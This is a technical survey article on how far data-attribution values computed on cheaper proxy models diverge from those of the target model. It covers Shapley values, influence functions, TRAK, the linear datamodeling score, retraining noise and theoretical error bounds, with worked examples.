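# Proxy models in data attribution: how far their values differ from those of the real model

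## What is a proxy model, and what does it stand in for?

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example, or group of examples, contributed to a machine learning model's behaviour. Developers use these estimates to find mislabelled examples and choose data for the next training run. A data market could use them to divide revenue among the artists or hospitals that supplied the data.

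The most direct way to measure how training data affects a model is to remove some of the data, retrain the model and see what changes. Retraining a large model even once takes a lot of compute, and attribution may need thousands of runs. Researchers therefore often calculate attribution values on a proxy model, which takes less compute, and apply them to the model they care about, the target model. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) describes this as common practice at large scale.

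### The target

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) ties the value of data to a fixed training set, a learning algorithm, and a score for the resulting model, so no example has a universal value. A patient's record may be more valuable for training a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, than for training a neural network. Its value should also change if the task changes from predicting whether someone develops heart disease to predicting the age at which they develop it.

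The choice of score can decide which examples stand out. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports experiments on language models trained on a mix of clean examples, examples with wrong answers, and examples with mismatched explanations. With the model and data fixed, the best behaviour to measure for finding the bad examples reversed depending on whether they had wrong answers or mismatched explanations.

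Attribution also requires deciding what gets the credit, such as a single image or everything one photographer supplied. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists this as a separate component of attribution. Adding up the scores of single images is a risky way to value a photographer because, as Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) note in *SurrogateSHAP*, such sums often underestimate a group's true influence.

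The learning algorithm here means the whole training procedure, including the network's architecture, its weight initialisation, and the optimiser with its settings. Two runs of the same procedure on identical data produce different networks because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. This variation is called retraining noise. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) therefore study the distribution of models that a procedure produces, so a value describes the data's average effect across runs.

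### Utility, leave-one-out and Shapley values

The utility function $U$ puts these choices into one number. For any subset $S$ of the training data, $U(S)$ is the score, such as test accuracy, that results from training on $S$ with the fixed procedure. The leave-one-out value of item $i$ in the full data set $D$ is the utility lost when $i$ alone goes missing:

$$U(D) - U(D \setminus \{i\})$$

Redundant data are a problem for this definition. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Helpful or Harmful Data?* that an example's score drops sharply when a similar example is added to the training set, because either can make up for the loss of the other.

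The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, looks at smaller subsets as well:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S) \right]$$

The term in square brackets is the utility that $i$ adds to one particular subset. The binomial term averages this over all subsets of the same size, and the factor $1/n$ averages over the $n$ possible sizes. We get the same value if we add the contributors' data one at a time, in every possible order, and average the rise in utility when $i$ joins.

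Two contributors might supply the training data for an image classifier whose accuracy is 0.50 with no data, 0.70 with contributor 1's data alone, 0.68 with contributor 2's data alone, and 0.80 with both.

| Order of joining | Contributor 1 adds | Contributor 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 |
| 2, then 1 | 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12 | 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.16 | 0.14 |

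The Shapley values sum to 0.30, which is exactly the gain from no data to all the data. The leave-one-out values, 0.12 and 0.10, leave 0.08 of the gain unassigned. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, consider the exact total useful when money is involved, while a correct ranking matters more for removing harmful data.

Averaging over every order of adding the data is questionable when some of the data derive from the rest, because it includes orders in which synthetic copies arrive before their originals. *Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) restricts the average to orders in which derived data come after their sources. This changes the value being estimated, even if the model and the data stay the same.

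### Influence functions, datamodels and TRAK

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example without any retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from a trained model and ask how its parameters would shift if one example $z$ had slightly more weight in the training loss. Removal is the same change with a weight of $-1/n$, so the loss at a test point rises by approximately

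$$\frac{1}{n} \, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z)$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, one with a single lowest point. Neural networks break that assumption. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found a close match with actual retraining on the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence. On standard image and text networks, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, found influence functions much less reliable.

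A linear datamodel requires a great deal of retraining. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of the training data and recorded each network's output on a chosen test image. They fitted a linear formula that predicts this output from a list of zeros and ones marking which training examples were present. An example's fitted weight is its attribution value, and adding the weights of the examples in a new subset gives the predicted output for that subset. The correlation between predicted and actual average outputs was above 0.99. For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, the fit at half-size subsets required 300,000 networks. Each took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor (GPU), for a total of about 59 days of GPU time. If each network took a day to train, the same design would take about 800 years on one machine.

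TRAK needs only a few trained networks. It first approximates the network's output as a linear function of the parameters near their final values, so that a gradient represents each training example. Each gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, so TRAK shortens it by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the inner products between examples. The result is in effect a logistic regression, for which a good leave-one-out approximation has existed since 1981. TRAK applies a simplified version of that approximation, averages over networks trained on random subsets of the data, and shrinks small scores to zero. Park and colleagues found that TRAK predicted the outputs of retrained networks about as well as datamodels did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

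Influence functions and TRAK normally use gradients from the target network, so their error comes from the approximations they make. If the gradients come from another network, that network is a proxy model and adds further error.

### Why exact values are out of reach

A set of $n$ contributors has $2^n$ subsets, and each subset needs its own training run. Lu and colleagues worked with a small image generator and 20 contributors. Training and scoring the generator on one subset took 234 minutes on average, so all 1,048,576 subsets, one after another, would take about 467 years. Their collection of paintings has 258 artists, so the number of subsets has 78 digits.

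Sampling $T$ random orders instead of using all of them reduces the count to roughly $T \times n$ training runs. The estimate is unbiased and its error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ (*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, 2026), so halving the error takes four times as many runs. With 100 orders, the 20 contributors above would still need 2,000 runs, or 325 days. Ghorbani and Zou reduce the number of runs by cutting an order short once more data barely changes the score, which introduces a small bias.

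Valuing single examples is harder than valuing contributors because there are many more of them. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, found that sampling with retraining could handle about a thousand examples for logistic regression and shallow networks, but did not finish in reasonable time on larger data sets or deep networks. Lin and colleagues estimate that training one diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, can take hundreds of GPU days. Leave-one-out values for the 20 contributors take 21 runs, about three and a half days, so *Concept Influence* (2026) is a little too sweeping when it describes both leave-one-out and Shapley retraining as needing a prohibitive amount of compute even for small models.

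### What a proxy replaces

Some proxies replace the learning algorithm. FreeShap, the method of Wang and colleagues, replaces the fine-tuning of a language model with kernel regression, which predicts a test label from the training labels and a table of similarities between examples. These similarities come from the pretrained network's gradients (the empirical neural tangent kernel). The table has to be computed only once, because each subset of the data uses part of it. Wu and colleagues use a K-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input according to the K training examples most similar to it. They measure similarity between embeddings, the vectors with which a pretrained network represents its inputs. Once the examples are sorted by similarity, a short recursion gives exact Shapley values for this classifier without training runs or sampling.

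Lu and colleagues also avoid training new models. They assume that a generator trained on only some of the artists' work would reproduce each of those artists' styles much as the full model does. To score a subset, they prompt the full model with the names of the artists in that subset and evaluate the images. On the 20-contributor task, this took 11 minutes per subset instead of 234.

Other proxies are smaller networks of the same kind as the real model. Lin and colleagues prune the trained diffusion model by deleting some of its parameters, then briefly fine-tune what is left on each subset, which they call sparsified fine-tuning. Khaddaj and colleagues train narrower versions of an image classifier, and language models with as few as 40 million parameters in place of 760 million.

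A proxy can also differ from the real model in its design or its starting weights. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe a model by its architecture family, such as the Transformer, and details such as the number of layers. Their proxies include networks from the real model's family with guessed details and networks from another family. They also compute attribution scores on networks that were never trained on the data.

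Differences in training settings are the easiest to overlook, since the proxy and the target may have the same architecture. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, describe how AI companies divide the work between two teams. A data team compares candidate data sets by training a small model on each, with identical settings. A second team trains the final model and tunes the settings to the data set it receives, especially the learning rate (the size of each training step). Even if the data team trained a full-size model, it would differ from the target because its settings would not be tuned to the data.

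Many proxies make several of these changes at once. Sparsified fine-tuning, for example, changes the network's size, its starting weights and the length of training. Comparing it with full retraining measures the combined error, but that comparison alone isn't enough to tell which of the three changes caused it.

### Cost and access

People usually use a proxy model because it costs less than using the real one. Wang, Wu and colleagues report that data teams at frontier AI companies routinely use small models to choose the data for full-scale training.

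People outside those companies also have limited access to the model. A musician who wants to know how much their recordings contributed to a commercial music generator can type in prompts and listen to the results, but cannot see the weights or rerun the training. Zhang and colleagues distinguish such cases by whether the developer discloses the architecture family and whether outsiders can query the model. In every case, they assume the outsider has the training data, since without it there is nothing to assign values to.

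How well someone can check a proxy's results depends on why they are using it. A developer who is short of computing power can usually still train the target model on a few subsets of the data and compare the results, but the musician cannot retrain it at all.

### Proxy error and sampling error

Values from a proxy can be wrong in two ways. Write $U$ for the target's utility function, $\hat U$ for the proxy's, $\phi(\cdot)$ for exact Shapley values and $\hat\phi$ for the values someone actually reports. Lu and colleagues split the total error as follows:

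$$\|\hat\phi - \phi(U)\| \;\le\; \|\hat\phi - \phi(\hat U)\| + \|\phi(\hat U) - \phi(U)\|$$

The first term on the right is sampling error, which comes from using too few subsets. In their method, it also includes the fitting error of the decision trees they use to interpolate between sampled subsets. The second term is proxy error, which comes from utility errors, the differences between $\hat U(S)$ and $U(S)$ on the same subset. Evaluating every subset would not remove it.

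In the two-contributor example, suppose a proxy gets three of the four utilities right but returns 0.66 instead of 0.70 for contributor 1 alone. The exact Shapley values on the proxy are then 0.14 for contributor 1 and 0.16 for contributor 2, which reverses the true ranking. More computation on this proxy can't correct the ranking, because the values are already exact for the proxy. Suppose instead that someone uses the target itself but samples only the order in which contributor 2 goes first. The estimates are 0.12 and 0.18, so the ranking is again wrong, but sampling the other order as well corrects it.

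Nearest-neighbour values are exact for their own classifier, so when they are used as values for a neural network, all their error is proxy error. Lu and colleagues isolated sampling error by using artificial ten-player games whose utilities came from a known formula. With 512 evaluations, the error relative to the true Shapley values was 0.085 for a standard regression estimator and 0.010 for their tree-based estimator. Sampling error therefore depends on the estimator as well as the number of subsets.

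When computing time is fixed, reducing either proxy error or sampling error can increase the other. Lu and colleagues compared several methods on the 20-contributor task, with image quality as the utility, and gave each method about as much computing time as ten full retrainings. They scored each method by how well its summed values ranked new subsets (the linear datamodeling score). Values from real retraining had no proxy error, but their rank correlation was below zero, which is unsurprising when 20 values are estimated from about ten subsets. The training-free proxy could evaluate about twenty subsets in the time needed for one retraining, and its rank correlation was 0.41. More computing time would keep reducing the sampling error of real retraining, but it would not remove the proxy error from the proxy's values.

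## How is the gap between proxy values and real values measured?

Measuring a proxy's error requires true values for comparison, but "true value" can mean an example's average effect over many retrainings, its effect on one particular trained network, or that network's response to a slight change in the example's weight. These three quantities nearly coincide for regularised logistic regression, because training always ends at the same minimum of the loss, but they can be almost unrelated for neural networks.

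### What counts as the true value

Most attribution methods aim at the average over retrainings. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, explain why with a standard decomposition. If $f(S)$ is the output of one network trained on subset $S$, and $\hat f(S)$ is the output that an attribution method predicts, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(S) - f(S))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(S) - \mathbb{E}f(S)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\, f(S)$$

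The last term is retraining noise, which no attribution method can reduce, so the best possible prediction is the average output.

An average over many networks may not explain why one deployed model misread a particular scan. Ilyas and Engstrom measure values for a single network by fixing the initial weights and the data order, so that the same data always produce the same network. An example's true value is then the change in output when the same run is repeated without it. Their method, MAGIC, predicts this change from the exact gradient of the final loss with respect to each example's weight, which it computes by differentiating backwards through every training step. When they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10 and repeated the run, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. Each test example takes about three to five times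 as much computation as training the network. Averaging these values over many seeds gives the average effect, but nobody can recover the values for one network from that average.

Influence functions start from the third meaning, a small reweighting. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, trace five differences between an influence estimate and retraining from scratch without the example:

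1. The estimate describes a change near the trained weights, while retraining starts again from the initial weights.
2. Practical versions add a damping term so that the matrix of second derivatives can be inverted. This has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained weights.
3. Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The estimate leaves out the effect of further training, which would change the network even with no example removed.
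4. The estimate replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. The software solves the resulting equations only approximately.

The first three differences change the quantity being estimated, and the last two are errors in computing it. Bae and colleagues found that the first three accounted for most of the gap in every neural network they tried. They defined a quantity that incorporates these three differences, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the network would change if it had to fit one example less well while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to their original values. The table gives the rank correlation between influence estimates and three quantities that could serve as the true influence, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

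| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples per network, one at a time, so the low correlations are imprecise. Still, the correlation with the PBRF is the highest in every row. Even if a proxy's influence values match the target's, both may be far from what retraining would show.

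Even the average over retrainings can miss an example's effect on how much predictions vary from run to run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines an example's influence as the difference between the distribution of outputs over training runs with the example and the distribution over runs without it. In a small regression problem, removing one example moved the average prediction most, but removing a different example changed the distribution most. The second removal moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

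When a model's behaviour affects its later training data, as in reinforcement learning, the definition must also specify what happens to the later data after an early experience is removed. The later data can stay as they were, or the altered model can collect new data. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) constructs a case where these two options give values with opposite signs. Rege argues that disagreements in this area are usually about which comparison people mean, and seldom about the quality of their estimates.

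### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK, measures how well attribution values predict the results of retraining. The evaluator draws random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of equal size, often half the training set, trains the target on each and records its output $f(S_j)$ on a test example. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of the values $\tau_i$ of the examples in it. The score is the Spearman correlation, which compares only ranks:

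$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\Big(\{f(S_j)\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^m\Big)$$

To test a proxy, the evaluator takes the values $\tau_i$ from the proxy and the outputs $f(S_j)$ from the target model. The final figure is an average over test examples.

Suppose a training set has four examples, and a proxy model gives them the values A = 0.40, B = 0.25, C = 0.10 and D = 0.05. The evaluator retrains the target model on each of the six possible pairs of examples.

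| Subset | Sum of proxy values | Rank | Target's output | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.65 | 1 | 2.1 | 3 |
| A, C | 0.50 | 2 | 2.6 | 1 |
| A, D | 0.45 | 3 | 2.2 | 2 |
| B, C | 0.35 | 4 | 1.9 | 4 |
| B, D | 0.30 | 5 | 1.6 | 5 |
| C, D | 0.15 | 6 | 0.8 | 6 |

The rank differences are 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their squares sum to 6. The LDS is therefore $1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)} \approx 0.83$.

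The missing 0.17 doesn't necessarily come from the proxy. A and B might be near-duplicates, so that their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their individual values. No four values could score 1 here, because ranking {A, C} above {A, D} requires C to be worth more than D, ranking {A, D} above {A, B} requires D to be worth more than B, and ranking {B, D} above {C, D} requires B to be worth more than C, which is a contradiction. Even exact Shapley values from the target model would therefore score below 1. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the related point that two different descriptions of how outputs depend on subsets can have the same individual values. They then get the same LDS, even if one predicts joint effects far better.

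A proxy's LDS is hard to interpret without the score that the same attribution method gets on the target itself. Zhang and colleagues provide this baseline by including a proxy with the same design as the target. The drop from the baseline to another proxy's score is due to substituting that proxy for the target.

LDS also doesn't measure the size of the values. Multiplying all four by 100 leaves the ranks unchanged. Subtracting 0.20 from each also leaves them unchanged, because every pair's total falls by 0.40. But C and D then have negative values and look harmful. A high LDS therefore doesn't show which examples hurt the model or how much money each contributor should get.

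Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions of TRAK and of EK-FAC, an influence-function method for large networks, had the wrong order of magnitude, and had to rescale them to fit on the same plot as the true losses. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) treats reducing the size of the errors and raising LDS as separate goals. Test examples with large influence values dominate the total squared error, while LDS counts every test example equally. The paper presents one algorithm for each goal, and each outperformed the existing alternatives on its own measure.

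### Comparing the values directly

A more direct test is to compute Shapley values on the target model for a small data set and correlate them with the proxy's. Wang and colleagues did this for FreeShap, their kernel method, with 1,000 training examples. On SST-2, which contains film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, the Pearson correlation was 0.65 and the Spearman correlation 0.50. The two can differ because a few large values can dominate a Pearson correlation, while a Spearman correlation gives the order of the many examples with values near zero as much weight as the order of the few important ones.

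The target's Shapley values are estimates from a limited number of random orders. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) measures this sampling error on a model simple enough for exact values. With 3,000 to 100,000 random orders, the median Kendall correlation with the exact ranking was 0.93 to 0.95. (Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.) Few people have the computing power to run that many orders on a neural network. Wang and colleagues generally found better agreement with 500 training examples than with 1,000. They suggest that values are larger in a smaller data set, so the same sampling error affects them less. Part of the disagreement at 1,000 examples may therefore come from sampling error in the target's values.

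Correlations can also hide errors that matter for payments. In the earlier example with two contributors, the true Shapley values were 0.16 and 0.14. If a proxy returned 0.29 and 0.01, the order and total would be right and both correlations would be 1, but the second contributor's share of the money would fall from 47% to 3%. Anyone who plans to divide revenue should therefore also report the differences in the values, or in the shares they imply.

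### Removal tests and mislabelled data

Removal tests measure the effect of acting on the proxy's values. The evaluator removes the examples that the proxy ranks highest, retrains the target, and compares the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number at random. The brittleness test, one of the checks Zhang and colleagues use, counts how many top-ranked examples must be removed before the target's prediction on a test input flips. These tests depend only on which examples are near the top, so the order within the removed group and everything below it could be wrong without changing the result.

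A good ranking can do poorly on a removal test when the training data is redundant. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) considers image generators trained on data in which more than half the images share an attribute. Removing the most influential half of the data still leaves many images with that attribute, and the generator may need only a few to reproduce it. The measured drop is then small, even though the model did learn the attribute from the removed images.

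Testing whether a method finds mislabelled examples takes much less compute, because it needs no retraining. The evaluator flips some labels on purpose and checks whether those examples get low values. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random mislabelled example gets a lower value than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. A method that assigned −1 to every mislabelled example and 0 to all others would have a perfect AUC, but it would not show which clean examples are valuable.

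In a less extreme case, Bae and colleagues found that the PBRF can identify mislabelled examples, even though influence functions, which approximate it closely, barely correlated with retraining from scratch. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for models with fewer parameters than training examples. Treating the model as linear causes substantial error in TRAK's values, but the most influential examples can still be distinguished from the uninfluential ones.

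*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) describes tests based on one application as a partial picture of quality. Such tests may be the only option for very large models. Park and colleagues estimate that LDS takes 100 to 500 trained models, and *Bergson* (2026), a software library for attribution, includes a retrieval test for models too large to retrain that often. The test checks whether the values pick out training texts that logically imply a given fact. When developers are choosing between whole data sets, a more useful measure is decision regret, which is how much performance the target model loses if they follow the proxy's choice.

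### Retraining noise

Any comparison with retrained networks includes noise between training runs, which can be larger than the effect of a single example. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained small image classifiers with and without each example, from ten random initialisations, and took five late checkpoints from each run. They tested whether each leave-one-out value differed from zero. The average p-value, the probability of an effect at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero, was 0.69 on 500 CIFAR-10 images. When only the data order varied between runs, it was still 0.49. Few pairs of training and test examples showed a consistent effect.

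Rankings are just as unstable. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) compares the values of CIFAR-10 images across five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out values and 0.038 for Shapley values. We shouldn't expect a proxy to closely match the ranking from one run when the real model's own rankings differ this much between runs.

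The effect of noise on a measured correlation follows from a short calculation. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance, across subsets, of the target's average output (the signal), and let $\lambda\sigma^2$ be the variance between runs on the same subset (the noise). Averaging $R$ runs per subset reduces the noise variance to $\lambda\sigma^2/R$. The noise is unrelated to the attribution values, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged, but it raises the variance of the outputs from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2(1 + \lambda/R)$. Dividing by the larger standard deviation gives

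$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

With $\lambda = 4$ and one run per subset, a perfect attribution would score only $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. With five runs per subset, it would score $1/\sqrt{1.8} \approx 0.75$. Adding more subsets doesn't raise these maximum scores.

In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) derive the same formula and measure $\lambda$ on three tasks. They trained 12,000 networks for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 for each of two language tasks: QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last two columns of the table give the formula's results for their median $\lambda$.

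| Task and network | Noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda$ | Highest possible Pearson score, 1 run | Highest possible Pearson score, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The language models start every run from the same pretrained weights, which probably explains part of the difference. A correlation of 0.40 measured from single runs would be about 0.84 without noise on CIFAR-10 but only 0.44 on QNLI, so scores from different tasks are hard to compare. Within one experiment, noise shrinks the scores of all methods by the same factor on each test example, so it is less likely to change which method scores highest.

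The formula applies to Pearson correlations, but LDS uses Spearman (rank) correlations. If predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of $\rho$ corresponds to a Spearman correlation of $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho/2)$, so the ceiling of 0.45 becomes 0.43. Vary and colleagues checked this relation in 220 settings and found average discrepancies below 0.006.

Repeated scores can agree closely and still all be too low, because noise lowers the expected score in every repetition. *dattri* (2024), another attribution library, reports small error bars for most methods when the evaluation uses new sets of random subsets, but small error bars don't rule out this bias.

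Vary and colleagues correct for noise by training the target at least twice on each subset. They estimate the noise variance from the spread between runs on the same subset, subtract its contribution from the total variance of the outputs, and recompute the correlation. With two runs per subset, they could reproduce the usual five-run LDS at the same accuracy with two to five times fewer retrainings.

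They also found that using too few subsets biases the score. For a true rank correlation of 0.40 and normally distributed data, their formula implies that the average score is about 0.03 too low with ten subsets, but less than 0.01 too low with 50. On CIFAR-10, scores from 32 subsets with a correction for this bias were as accurate as scores from 96 subsets without the correction.

The attribution values are also noisy because they depend on which trained network supplied the gradients. Averaging the values from several networks raises the LDS, and Vary and colleagues could usually predict the LDS of a large group of networks from only two networks. Someone testing a proxy could use this prediction to tell a poor proxy from one that only needs averaging over more runs.

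All these corrections treat the average over runs as the true value. Zhang and colleagues point out that LDS evaluates attribution for a class of training runs, so it cannot test whether values explain a particular checkpoint. Their objection applies to the usual version of LDS, which retrains with new random seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem by repeating the target's exact initial weights and data order in every retraining, but this requires full control over the target's training.

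The distinction matters for one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, in which they trained proxies to imitate the outputs of a specific target network. The imitation did little to improve LDS, but it may still have brought the values closer to those of that one network, which the usual LDS would not measure.

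## What does theory guarantee about the size of the gap?

Theory can bound the difference between a proxy's Shapley values and the target's without anyone computing the target's values. The bound depends on the size of the utility errors.

### The general bound

Write $E(S) = \hat U(S) - U(S)$ for the utility error on subset $S$. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of utilities, and the weights are the same for every model, so

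$$\phi_i(\hat U) - \phi_i(U) = \phi_i(E)$$

Because the Shapley value is linear in the utility, the error in example $i$'s value is $\phi_i(E)$, the Shapley value computed with the utility error $E$ as the utility. Suppose $E$ always lies between $-e$ and $e$. Adding example $i$ to a subset can then change $E$ by at most $2e$. Since $\phi_i(E)$ is an average of such changes, each value is off by at most $2e$.

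*Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* uses this bound to control the effect of rounding the weights in a nearest-neighbour model. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide what to keep in a model's context, adds the error from sampling $M$ random orders. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of the $n$ values is off by at most

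$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}} + 2e$$

where $B$ limits how much one item can change the utility. For 20 items, $B = 0.2$, $e = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the sampling term falls from 0.073 with 100 orders to 0.007 with 10,000. The proxy term stays at 0.02.

If two values can each be off by $2e$, it seems that the difference between them could be off by $4e$. The limit is actually $2e$, because the terms for subsets containing both examples or neither cancel. A formula in *Data Banzhaf* reduces, for Shapley values, to

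$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=0}^{n-2} \ \underset{|S|=k}{\text{average}} \big[U(S\cup\{i\}) - U(S\cup\{j\})\big]$$

where $S$ contains neither example. Each bracket compares two utilities, so it is off by at most $2e$, and so is the average. The order of two examples is therefore safe if their true values differ by more than $2e$. It is also safe if the proxy's values differ by more than $2e$, which is easier to check.

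In the example with two contributors, the true accuracies were 0.70 with contributor 1's data alone and 0.68 with contributor 2's, and the Shapley values were 0.16 and 0.14. Suppose a proxy swaps the two accuracies and gets the other two utilities right. The largest utility error is 0.02, but the values become 0.14 and 0.16, so the ranking reverses. The difference between the values changes by 0.04, exactly $2e$. If the proxy instead returned 0.69 for both contributors, an error of 0.01, the values would tie at 0.15. No general guarantee can therefore allow a larger error than this guarantee does.

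### The bound for pruned models

Lin and colleagues prove a bound for sparsified fine-tuning, in which a pruned copy of the trained model is briefly fine-tuned on each subset. For each subset, take the difference in score between the best possible pruned model and the best possible full-size model. Let $C$ be a limit on the expected value of the largest such difference over all subsets. Their Proposition 2 considers the $n$ Shapley values from the pruned model and the $n$ values from full retraining as two vectors. As the number of fine-tuning steps goes to infinity, the expected distance between these vectors is at most

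$$2\sqrt{n}\,C$$

Lin and colleagues first show that fine-tuning reaches the best pruned model on each subset. For a convex loss with a gradient that doesn't change too abruptly, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate brings the loss to its minimum, and the excess after $k$ steps shrinks at least as fast as $1/k$. The only remaining error in each utility is then the difference bounded by $C$. They next write the Shapley values as a matrix multiplied by the list of all $2^n$ utilities. The absolute weights in each row add up to 2, so each value is off by at most $2C$, which matches the general bound. The square root of the sum of the $n$ squared errors is therefore at most $2\sqrt{n}\,C$.

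Diffusion models don't satisfy the assumptions. Their loss is not convex, and Lin and colleagues fine-tuned for only 200 to 1,000 steps. The proof also concludes that fine-tuning finds the same parameters as the best pruned model, which requires the loss to have a single minimum. Convexity doesn't guarantee this, because a convex loss can have a flat bottom, where different parameters have the same loss but may produce images of different quality.

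The more serious problem is that nobody has measured $C$. Lin and colleagues support the assumption with the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a sparse network can perform about as well as a dense one. In their checks, they report correlations between pruned and fully retrained models. Constant shifts don't affect correlations, so these results can't be used to calculate $C$.

Measuring $C$ directly would require finding the largest error over all subsets, and 20 contributors have more than a million subsets. Suppose someone retrains the target on 100 random subsets and finds no error above 0.01. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the error exceeds 0.01 on at most about 3% of subsets, which could still be about 31,000 of them.

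The factor $\sqrt{n}$ is also more pessimistic than it needs to be, because the values cannot all be off by $2C$ at once. To shift contributor 1's value by $2C$, the proxy must score every subset with contributor 1 too high by $C$ and every subset without contributor 1 too low by $C$. Those errors leave everyone else's value unchanged. For a general limit, choose any numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ whose squares sum to 1. Rearranging the Shapley formula gives

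$$\sum_i x_i\,\phi_i(E) = \sum_S \frac{E(S)}{\binom{n}{|S|}}\left(\bar x_S - \bar x_{D\setminus S}\right)$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average of $x_i$ over the members of $S$, or zero if $S$ is empty. In most subsets of moderate size, the averages inside and outside the subset are close. The usual variance formula for sampling without replacement limits their difference at each size, and adding up all the sizes gives a total below $\pi e$. The distance between the two vectors of values is therefore less than $\pi e$ for any number of contributors. With the 258 artists in one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, $2\sqrt{n}$ is about 32, so this limit is about ten times lower. It still requires knowing $e$.

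### Why the worst case says little

Suppose 1,000 training examples raise a classifier's accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9. Their Shapley values sum to 0.4, so the average is 0.0004. A proxy would be unusually good if its accuracy were within 0.01 of the target's on every subset, but the bound would still allow each value to be off by 0.02, or 50 times the average. Even the joint limit of $\pi e$ would allow a typical error of about 0.001, more than twice the average.

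An example of average value is guaranteed not to appear harmful only if $e$ is below 0.0002. On a test set of 10,000 images, that would allow the proxy and the target to differ by at most one correct answer on any subset.

The guarantee is more useful when the data is divided into a few large groups, because splitting it into more groups makes the values smaller without tightening the bound. If four hospitals supplied the same 1,000 examples, their average value would be 0.1, and an error of 0.02 would often not change their ranking.

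### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

The worst case requires utility errors that closely follow which examples are in the subset. If the errors are unrelated to each other instead, they mostly cancel. Suppose the error on each subset is an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The variance of the error in a Shapley value is then

$$\mathrm{Var}\,\phi_i(E) = \frac{2s^2}{n^2}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1} \approx \frac{4s^2}{n^2}$$

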